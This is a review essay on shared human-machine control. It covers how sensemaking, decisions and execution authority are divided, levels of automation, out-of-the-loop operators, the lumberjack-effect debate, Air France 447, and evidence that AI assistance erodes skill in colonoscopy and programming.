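# Who understands, decides and acts: out-of-the-loop operators and blurred accountability in shared human-machine control

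## What are the parts of control, and who can hold each one?

In shared human-machine control, a person and an automated system jointly steer a process while it runs. Airline crews share control with autopilots, drivers with lane-keeping systems, and air-defence crews with missile batteries that can track and engage targets by themselves. Software engineers have recently begun to supervise AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks through other software. The operator is the person who controls or supervises such a system while it runs, or who can intervene in it.

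Engineers and psychologists have studied these arrangements for half a century, and almost from the start they have worried about operators who carry very high responsibility but have very little to do. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs of this kind. Such an operator may lose track of the process, and may then have to answer for an outcome that a machine largely produced. How likely this is depends on which parts of control the person still holds and which the machine has taken over, so assessing it requires a list of those parts.

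### The control loop and its four parts

Engineers describe control as a loop. A controller perceives the state of a process, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result, then repeats the cycle. A driver sees the car drift towards the edge of the lane, decides to correct, turns the wheel and watches the car straighten. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) define control as having enough influence on a situation that it develops, or stays, the way the controller prefers. By this definition, the driver has control of the car, while a passenger who shouts a warning only has influence on it.

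Much of the military and aviation literature uses a version of the loop that John Boyd, a former US fighter pilot, described in four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. More than one party can take part in the loop. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a battle tank in "hunter-killer" mode. The commander observes, orients and decides by searching through an independent sight and selecting the next target, and the gunner acts by shooting at it.

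For questions of risk and blame it helps to cut the loop slightly differently, into four parts:

- **Sensemaking** is turning observations into an understanding of what is happening and what will happen next.
- **Decision-making** is choosing an action, given an understanding of the situation.
- **Execution ability** is having the skill, means, information and time to carry out an action.
- **Execution authority** is having permission to carry out an action, by rule or by the system's design.

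Four people can hold one part each. Suppose a family on holiday has rented a car with a manual gearbox. The daughter reads the weather warnings and works out that the last ferry home will leave early. Her mother decides that they should set off at once. The uncle is the only one who can drive the car that day, because the father has his wrist in plaster, but the rental contract permits only the father to drive. Nobody has misunderstood the situation or chosen badly, but the car stays where it is because nobody has both the ability and the permission to drive it. The rental company could end the deadlock by adding the uncle to the contract. It would then be using a further power called change authority, which is permission to alter who holds control.

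Each part of control can be divided further. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) notes that a user and a machine may share authority over sensing, or one may have the authority while the other carries out the sensing. For example, an operator might be entitled to choose where a drone's camera points while software does the pointing. If the software also chooses, the operator's understanding depends on a selection the operator did not make.

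Some scholars would object to applying the second item on the list, decision-making, to a machine. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats it as settled that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a philosophically, ethically or legally relevant sense. The objection has force, because "the machine decided" can suggest that the machine takes the blame. But something in the loop determines which action comes next, and it makes a practical difference whether a person does this at the time or a program does it from instructions written months before. Decision-making here means that function, and using the term this way leaves open whether a machine could ever bear responsibility. The same paper uses "select" for this function when it defines autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage targets" without human input at the time.

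### Ten levels, four stages and three labels

The best-known attempt to describe how control is divided came from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate remote vehicles and mechanical arms at sea. Divers were reaching the limit of how deep they could go, and no robot of the time could do varied work unaided. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer runs short stretches of a task by itself while a person monitors it and gives it new instructions from time to time.

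For example, to remove a nut from a bolt with a prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the operator pressed buttons that stored a sequence of commands: grip the nut, turn it 180 degrees, pull. If the arm then measured a force above a set value, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated the sequence; if the force was lower, the nut was free. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick, or halt the arm with a stop button. Otherwise, the computer decided after each turn whether to continue, using the plan and threshold the operator had chosen.

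Sheridan and Verplank arranged such possibilities on a scale of ten levels of automation. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person afterward only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

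The scale is most useful in the middle. The machine's proposal and the operator's screen may be identical at levels 5 and 6, but doing nothing has the opposite effect. An operator who has dozed off blocks the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

However, the scale mostly ranks systems by who has the final say. For example, two air-defence systems might both wait for approval before firing, but one shows its operators the radar returns while the other shows only a symbol labelled "hostile". Both systems are at level 5, and both crews have the same right to refuse, but the second crew has far less information on which to base a refusal.

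In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a way to record that difference. They separated four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Under this model, the second air-defence system is highly automated in the first two stages and much less so in the third. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, on the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

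The stages may not predict how operators will behave. Replying to comments by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that predictions then diverge from real-life observations. This seriously limits the use of the stages to forecast performance. It matters less for describing a design, which is all an inventory of control needs the stages to do.

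Later authors have revised the single scale in several ways. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, reviewed schemes with four levels, ten levels and more, and concluded that one axis was too few. They used two axes, automation (how much of the task the machine performs) and technical autonomy (how independently it performs that share). In their example, a diagnostic program with low automation only suggests diagnoses to a physician, while one with high automation reaches a diagnosis and orders the medication itself. At either level of automation, the program may have low autonomy, following fixed rules on a closed dataset, or higher autonomy, learning from past cases and drawing data from other systems. Two fully self-driving cars can likewise differ greatly in how predictable they are.

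*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) addresses another weakness, the habit of treating the machine as a helper until it takes over. It lists twenty types of decision authority, ten in which an AI system assists a human decision-maker and ten in which a person contributes to an AI system's decision. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) separates the actor that orchestrates a process from the actor that executes each activity. Either may be a person, a rule-based system or an AI agent. It classifies execution by the main actor, so an employee who registers an invoice counts as working manually even if software has filled in the data. That is reasonable for an organisation chart, but in an inquiry into a wrong payment it would hide the software's role, and the error may have entered with the data.

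Despite such repairs, scales of levels remain in wide use, and they still present automation as progress in one direction. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) reviewed examples from several fields and found that all of them run from dependence on people to independence, with the implicit assumption that the system will replace the person in everything except possibly oversight. The review defines authority as the *ability* to control analysis, organising, deciding and acting. This definition doesn't cover cases where a person has authority or ability but not both, such as the uncle in the rental car.

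Public debate now mostly uses three shorter labels instead of the scales. A person "in the loop" takes an active part in the system's operation, a person "on the loop" supervises and intervenes when necessary, and a system with the person "out of the loop" runs without direct human intervention. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the loop metaphor conceals more than it conveys. Early work on remote-controlled machines involved a real loop, in which signals came in from sensors and instructions went back to motors. The everyday phrase "keep me in the loop" is about information, and someone who receives a copy of a message need not act on it. A company can therefore use the phrase "in the loop" to suggest that a person governs a machine's outputs when that person only sees them.

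Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that decision systems contain no loop, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information. That seems right for a single triage recommendation or loan refusal, but it is less convincing for an aircraft or for a software agent that reads the result of each command before issuing the next. In both cases, though, they are right that a label such as "in the loop" does not specify what the person can see or when the person can act on it. Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who lacks the current understanding or engagement needed to control a process they are supposed to control. Their experiments show that an operator can be out of the loop in this sense while sitting at the controls.

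### Ability, authority and responsibility

Levels and stages describe who performs a function but give little indication of whether that party is competent or permitted to perform it. In an account first published online in 2011, Frank Flemisch and colleagues who worked on highly automated cars distinguished ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is having the means or skill to perceive, choose an adequate action and act, including resources such as time and tools. Authority is what an actor may and may not do, which the system's designer usually settles in advance. Control is the influence the actor actually exercises, since an actor can have ability and authority without using them. People assign responsibility beforehand to motivate action, and assess it afterwards, when someone has to answer for the result.

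From these definitions the group derived a rule of proportion, extending earlier work by David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker on the tie between authority and responsibility. For any actor, and for any portion of control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The group writes that it "would not be wise" to give authority to an actor without the ability. Permission does not supply skill or time, so the actor will act late or badly, or will obstruct a better action. For example, if a child runs into the road and the car will reach the child before the driver can react, a design that lets only the driver brake gives authority to the party that cannot use it. Excess authority can also do harm when a party that lacks understanding overrides one that has it.

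The left-hand half, which limits responsibility to what a person has permission to change, rests on fairness and on the purpose of assigning responsibility. Someone who had no permission to change an outcome could have prevented it only by breaking the rules, so blaming them would punish them for obeying. Responsibility assigned in advance is meant to motivate people to act, but it cannot do so when the system or the rules forbid the action. In the 2011 account's extreme case, automation performs the whole control task while the human operator keeps all of the responsibility. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control share this concern but ask for more than permission. They want the system to respond to human reasons, and its outcomes to be traceable to people who understood their role.

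Together, the two halves imply that responsibility should not exceed ability either, but ability, authority and responsibility need not be equal. The inequality still holds when a car is able to steer itself at a speed at which the law does not yet allow it to. Too large a gap creates pressures, though. People who rate their ability highly tend to want matching authority, and a bystander who was able and free to help someone in danger may be held responsible for doing nothing. The inequality can be used to check a design but not to measure one, because the quantities are rough. The group concedes that hardly anyone can express the distribution of responsibility as a number before an accident; percentages appear afterwards, in lawsuits.

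The group also distinguished two kinds of authority. Control authority is permission to exercise control as it is currently distributed, and change authority is permission to alter that distribution. Their test case was HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles that offered three modes: assisted driving, semi-automated driving with adaptive cruise control, and highly automated driving. Normally only the driver could switch modes, and the car could only suggest a switch. The car could start shifting control towards the driver if conditions exceeded its abilities or if it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could take more control to brake in an emergency, or to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver ignored a series of alarms.

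HAVEit did not fully follow the rule. In an emergency, the driver kept the authority to override the car even though the designers assumed the driver could no longer react in time. They knowingly accepted this mismatch because the law then required that a driver could always override the automation. The distribution of control that engineering favours can therefore differ from the one the law permits, and a designer may have to choose which mismatch to accept.

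Later work introduced specific terms for change authority. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) sorts transfers of control into four types, according to who initiates them and in which direction control moves. It calls a system adaptive if the machine changes the level of automation, and adaptable if the machine may propose options but the person chooses. Adaptable systems preserve human authority but add to the person's workload by requiring more decisions. An earlier paper on drones, *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008), pointed out that choosing the operating mode is itself a decision, and that operator and machine may prefer different modes.

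The four-part division of control combines the stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described in 2000 with the 2011 account by Flemisch's group. Sensemaking merges the first two stages, and decision-making is the third. The fourth stage, implementing the action, splits into execution ability and authority, following the distinction Flemisch's group drew. Execution ability is narrower than that group's "ability", which also covers perceiving and choosing. The 2008 drone work came close to the same combination by breaking tasks down along Boyd's loop and attaching specific authority and responsibilities to each operating mode.

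Recent work on AI agents gives an independent reason for separating ability from authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) surveys systems that diagnose and repair faults in computer services, and ranks them by the strongest action they take without a new human decision. An agent that chooses its own diagnostic queries is more capable than one that follows a script, but if it can only read data, it still has no authority to change anything. A simple controller may be allowed to carry out one pre-approved repair without having any general ability to diagnose faults. The survey's levels do not depend on a model's size or fluency, which is useful because an articulate assistant can easily seem to have more power than it does.

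### Can anyone divide control cleanly?

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who studied teams of people and robots, raised an objection that applies to every scheme so far. In their work on "coactive design" in the early 2010s, they argued that assigning functions one by one misdescribes joint activity, because what each party can do well depends on what the other is doing, and a change in one party's role changes the work of both. When two people carry a table through a doorway, for example, each feels the other's pull and adjusts to it, and there is no good answer to which of them controls the table. A chart of who holds each function could therefore be entirely correct even if the team works badly. On this view, the designer's main task is to support the interdependence between the parties, so that each can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next,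 and direct it when needed.

The objection is right about design, but it also exposes a weak point in any allocation, which is that assigning a part to "both" parties doesn't specify how they will divide the work. They may share a task by working on it at the same moment, or trade it by taking turns, a distinction the undersea researchers had already drawn in the 1970s. A steering wheel on which driver and car both exert force will fail differently from one that they hand back and forth. It is also possible that neither party holds a part. Flemisch's group described a case in which the driver believes that the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as the one in control, which leaves the vehicle without a controller even if the manual assigns one.

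Yet interdependent parts can still fail one at a time. The members of the rental-car family depended on each other completely, but it was still possible to say exactly which two parts of control had become separated. Accident investigators and courts have to ask who was permitted to act and whether that person had time to. It is therefore sensible to treat an allocation as a first description, and then to ask how the holder of each part depends on the others. In the air-defence example, it is accurate to record that the crew holds the decision, and the next question is what the crew needs from the machine to decide well.

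### Six allocations out of eighty-one

If the person, the machine or both can hold each of the four parts of control, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible allocations. A ten-level scale cannot distinguish them all, however its levels are worded, because at least one level would have to cover nine or more allocations.

Part of the rule about authority is that every party with authority must also have the ability. Ability and authority can be assigned in nine ways, and only five meet this requirement. Sensemaking and decision-making can also be assigned in nine ways, so 45 of the 81 possible allocations meet the requirement and 36 break it. The count treats each part of control as all or nothing, which is seldom true of real systems, but it suggests how easily a designer who thinks only about functions can create a mismatch.

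Six allocations recur often enough to serve as reference points. The holders in the table are those of normal operation.

| Allocation and real system | Sensemaking | Decision-making | Execution ability | Execution authority | Risk to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control: a car without driver assistance | Person | Person | Person | Person | Overload, fatigue and slow reactions |
| Decision support: a program that suggests diagnoses to a physician | Both | Person | Person | Person | The physician follows a wrong suggestion, or takes the program's silence as reassurance |
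| Advisory that a person must carry out: TCAS, the airliner system that instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision | Both | Machine | Person | Person | The pilot carries out a machine's error, or hesitates between conflicting instructions |
| Machine action after human approval: an AI coding agent set to ask before each command | Both | Both | Both | Machine, once the person approves | Approval becomes routine and the person stops checking |
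| Machine action with a human veto: the Patriot air-defence missile system in automatic mode | Both | Both | Machine | Machine, unless the person objects | The person has too little time or information to object |
| Full autonomy: stock-trading programs | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Errors spread faster than people can intervene, and it is unclear who should answer for them |

The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a well-known example of the last row. A large number of trading programs, together with other factors, caused the crash, and new market rules followed, as Flemisch and colleagues recount. By 2018 such programs made roughly three-quarters of all trades on US stock markets. People had designed the programs and switched them on, but no person held any of the four parts on the timescale of individual trades.

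Two systems can match on all four parts and still differ in what happens when the person does nothing, as the approval and veto rows show. The count of 81 leaves out this difference, but Sheridan and Verplank's fifth and sixth levels capture it. An adequate description of a system must therefore state the default as well as who holds each part.

AI agents are also hard to place in the table, because one agent may move through several rows during a single task. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that users tend to specify the result they want far more explicitly than the authority they are giving away. A user may be happy for an agent to gather information but still expect to make the important decisions, without having said where the agent's authority ends. The agent could ask permission at every step, but repeated requests become a burden. Referring a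 hard case to a person also achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it. The person then has authority without ability, which the right-hand half of the 2011 rule forbids.

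## What happens to people who stop making sense of the situation themselves?

Operators usually lose their understanding of a process gradually, as a machine takes over the work that kept it current, and the loss can stay hidden until they have to act. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a constant level, and a pipe below the tank begins to leak. A person working the valve by hand would have to open it a little further every few minutes, and would soon wonder why. The controller makes the same corrections automatically, so the level on the screen stays flat and the operator thinks nothing is happening. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate and the tank drains.

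### How an operator falls out of the loop

People who stop making sense of the situation themselves usually stop paying attention first. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, cites vigilance experiments from around 1950. In these, even highly motivated people could not watch a display on which very little happened for more than about half an hour without missing things. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reliable machine makes it worse, because an operator who has checked it a hundred times and found nothing wrong has a sensible reason to look elsewhere.

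Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on how far drivers' attention drifts. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more once the partially automated system was on, while others did not.

Operators who keep watching a process can still lose track of what it is doing, because monitoring takes less thought than controlling. A person who controls a process by hand predicts what each action will do and then sees whether the prediction was right, while a person who monitors it sees the same readings but does not need to predict anything. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators keep in mind a set of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, and this takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift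 to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Automation also changes the feedback that reaches the operator. Bainbridge used the term camouflage for cases like the leaking tank, where automatic control cancels out the early signs of a fault until the trend can no longer be corrected. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor for unusual corrections as well as unusual readings.

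Skill fades more slowly. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. When people stop practising, they first lose their timing and their sense of how much force to use. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may therefore control the plant like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

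Operators can lose awareness of the situation within minutes, and a good handover can restore it. Their skills take months to fade and return only with practice. A briefing therefore helps a skilled operator whose attention has been elsewhere, but does little for one who has forgotten how to fly the aircraft. Even a pilot who has just finished simulator training may not understand the situation when an autopilot disconnects without warning.

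### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge ran no experiment. She combined other people's findings into an argument that the usual way of automating a plant defeats its own purpose. It has seven premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties. The main ones are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.
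2. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use.
3. Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the process. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind only by using it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
4. Good decisions require an up-to-date picture of the process. An operator who must act at once has had no time to build one.
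5. Nobody can watch for rare events for long, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Someone must then notice when the alarm is broken.
6. If the computer decides faster than a person, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.
7. The machine usually needs help when something has gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter load.

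She concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone already in control can do. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the most spending on training. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. By her account, the operators had good reason to do so.

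The sixth premise is the easiest to dispute, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A dispatcher who could never have computed the best route for an aircraft can still see that a proposed route crosses closed airspace. Bainbridge accepted that operators could judge whether a computer's decisions were broadly acceptable. But she replied that a company often installs the computer because human judgement is not good enough for the job, and it is then unclear by what standard the operator should overrule it. The premise therefore holds best where the person has no independent test to apply.

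Some of the studies she cites also suggest that automation does not always weaken understanding. In one experiment, pilots reported planning less deeply when the autopilot was dealing with abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, but more deeply during emergencies in the aircraft itself, apparently because the autopilot had freed them to think. Automation can therefore support understanding if operators use the freed attention to think about the problem.

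Bainbridge's argument also applies only to processes that must keep running and that give a person a few minutes to understand them, such as flying an airliner. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, she would have the machine shut it down without involving anyone. If a failure develops within seconds, no operator could help, however alert. She thought that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, or should not exist if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

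### Awareness in the laboratory

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect directly. Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Students worked through a navigation task either without help or with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend choices. Depending on the condition, the system recommended an option, acted if the student agreed, acted unless the student objected, or did everything by itself. The system then failed, and the students had to decide alone.

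Students who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure, and low awareness was associated with slow decisions. Students with intermediate levels of control did better. Those under full automation could still report the facts on the display about as well as the others, but they understood less of what the facts meant.

That pattern led Endsley and Kiris to blame the shift from active to passive processing. If the students had stopped looking, their perception should have suffered as well. They had no other task, and they did not report a lighter workload under automation. The inference is sensible but indirect, because the experiment varied the level of control and not the style of thinking. It also did not test loss of expertise, because the students had known the task only briefly.

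Later results were less consistent. In the dynamic control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness tended to rise with automation, probably because participants with less to do had more time to follow what was happening. That gain tends to disappear when people have a second task competing for their attention, as most operators do at work.

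### Do operators fall harder from a higher level?

More automation might help more while it works and hurt more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because the highest trees fall the hardest. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the data, or works more independently within a stage.

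The group's main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that it published in 2014. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (C − D) / N

C is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in opposite order, and N is the total number of pairs. τ is −1 if performance falls at every step up in automation and +1 if it rises at every step.

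| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance when the person has to resume the task | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The results are in the directions the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefit is far stronger than the evidence for the harm. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only the benefit below the usual 0.05 threshold. Tau also ignores the size of a difference, so a one-second delay and a complete failure to recover can produce the same score.

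The meta-analysis is best known for claiming that the harm grows sharply when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The proposed explanation is that people remember a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words they have produced better than words they have read.

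This boundary would be valuable for designers, who could automate analysis freely and keep people involved in choosing. But only two of the six experiments measured how people performed when they had to resume the task, and both came from a research group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The researchers also found the boundary by searching the data afterwards. It is better treated as a promising hypothesis than an established threshold.

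### The nuclear control-room studies

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning already doubted that such models describe operators in complex systems. They argued that these systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) revisited four nuclear simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when parts of the system failed. The researchers searched the performance data, video and interviews for episodes in which operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected decline was absent. In a study from 1998, they tried to rate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, and found that they could reach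 almost any answer depending on which activities they counted. If nobody can rank real work by degree of automation, a law relating that degree to performance is hard to apply.

The two remaining studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written procedure a computer carried out. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures. The other study used licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. It became the centre of the dispute when Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published it in detail in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction, and neither workload nor performance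 after failures changed measurably.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The failure was a relief valve that did not close, while the computerised procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults might well help them manage that one. A proper test would have made the procedure system crash or recommend a wrong step. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails.

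The measure of awareness was also weak, because it only asked operators to rate how important various plant readings had been after each scenario. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews, the study could also have missed a real effect on performance. In contrast to the measured results, the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and worse cooperation with the system as automation increased.

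In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the two sceptics answered each criticism and maintained that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. They make a reasonable point about the burden of proof, since Wickens and colleagues themselves concede that the meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators in realistic settings, and call the question open. Evidence from other complex workplaces is encouraging but does not settle it. In railway signalling, Balfe's *Impact of Automation* found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disrupted periods, and that performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. However, a disrupted timetable makes the signaller's work harder without involving a failure of the automation.

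*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continued the dispute over the valve experiment. It uses three aviation safety events to argue that a narrow definition of automation failure excludes much of what goes wrong in practice. For example, a computer can work exactly as its designers intended while using bad data from its sensors. Such cases are worth studying, but the valve experiment still isn't a good test of automation failure, because its procedure system was still giving the crews sound support.

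An experiment with professional crews in a realistic simulator could settle the disagreement. All crews would have the same displays, but for some the automation would only analyse the plant's state, while for others it would also select the next action. The automation would then fail without warning, and only once, because people who have seen one failure watch for the next. Researchers would measure what the crews knew about the plant just before the failure, and how well they performed before and after. If the lumberjack effect holds, crews whose automation selected the actions should recover more slowly, and their poorer awareness before the failure should explain much of the delay. If the sceptics are right, the difference should be close to zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter for design.

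Such an experiment would be expensive because, by the standard calculation, it would need about 64 crews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation). Testing the same crews repeatedly would reduce the number needed, but they would no longer be surprised. The dispute may therefore last for some time. For now, the sensible reading is that more automation probably makes recovery harder on average, but nobody has measured well how large the effect is for experts.

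### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, describes how two co-pilots received control of an aircraft whose state they did not understand. The captain had left the cockpit for a planned rest about eight minutes before the trouble began.

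Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the speed readings inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and so did the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and the aircraft had begun to climb steeply.

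The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. According to the BEA, the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling and so never tried to recover.

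The crew had full authority throughout, and the aircraft still responded to the controls. Lowering the nose early enough would probably have saved it. But the crew couldn't explain what they were seeing and hearing, and the instruments made this harder. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the speed data as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly but briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

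Passive monitoring does not fully explain the accident. The crew had been discussing the weather ahead, and the BEA pointed to surprise, the breakdown of teamwork and the design of the warnings as well. It also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, so they had probably never acquired those skills. The accident shows how little time a crew may have to rebuild an understanding that the automation had made unnecessary a minute earlier. A single accident is not enough to estimate how often such handovers go wrong, because crews who recover leave far less of a record. French prosecutors later brought both Air France and Airbus to trial.

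### Skills that fade and skills that never form

There is less evidence on long-term skill than on awareness, because few researchers can follow professionals for months. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This partly contradicts Bainbridge's second premise, on manual skill, and supports the third, on knowledge. People may retain well-learned movements for years, but they need regular practice at working out what is going on.

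A medical study has since raised the same concern about AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI software to highlight possible growths on the video image. They looked only at procedures done without the software, and compared the adenoma detection rate in the three months before its introduction with the rate in the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

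Before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After its introduction, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower in the later period. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the decline.

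The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the drop, including busier schedules or a different mix of patients. Staff might also have steered particular patients towards the software. Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to seeing a box around each suspicious patch may search less actively without one, but might recover within days of the software being removed. Researchers would need a control group and repeated tests after withdrawing the software to tell these explanations apart.

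Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with people who were still learning. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, they asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The AI users finished the tasks slightly sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

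The quiz came right after the tasks, so the result shows what people learned in one session and is only weak evidence of their abilities a year later. But it bears on Bainbridge's suspicion in 1983 that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack them. A programmer who learns a library by handing over the work may similarly lack the skills needed to supervise an AI agent that uses it, the most important of which is debugging.

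How the engineers used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who had it write their code tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about its code, often did about as well as people working alone. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, and more curious engineers may learn more whatever tool they have. Still, the pattern fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation for their students three decades earlier, since the engineers who kept doing some of the thinking were the ones who understood the result.

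## When does supervising or taking over demand too much of a person?

Even an operator who understands a process can fail if too much work arrives at once, or if they regain control with too little time to act. Automation can make both more likely even as it lowers the average workload. Suppose a worker who runs one pump by hand is busy for thirty minutes of every hour. The company then automates its pumps and puts the worker in charge of ten, each needing about two minutes of attention an hour. The worker is now busy for twenty minutes an hour. But when a dip in the power supply stops all ten pumps, the worker has twenty minutes of work to do at once and reaches the last pump only after eighteen minutes.

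Automating execution removes the steady part of the work and leaves the irregular part. It also frees time, which an employer may fill by giving each person more machines to supervise. The remaining tasks can also take longer than before. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg point out that an air traffic controller who takes over has to understand both the situation and what the automation had been doing about it. That may take longer than handling the same problem without automation.

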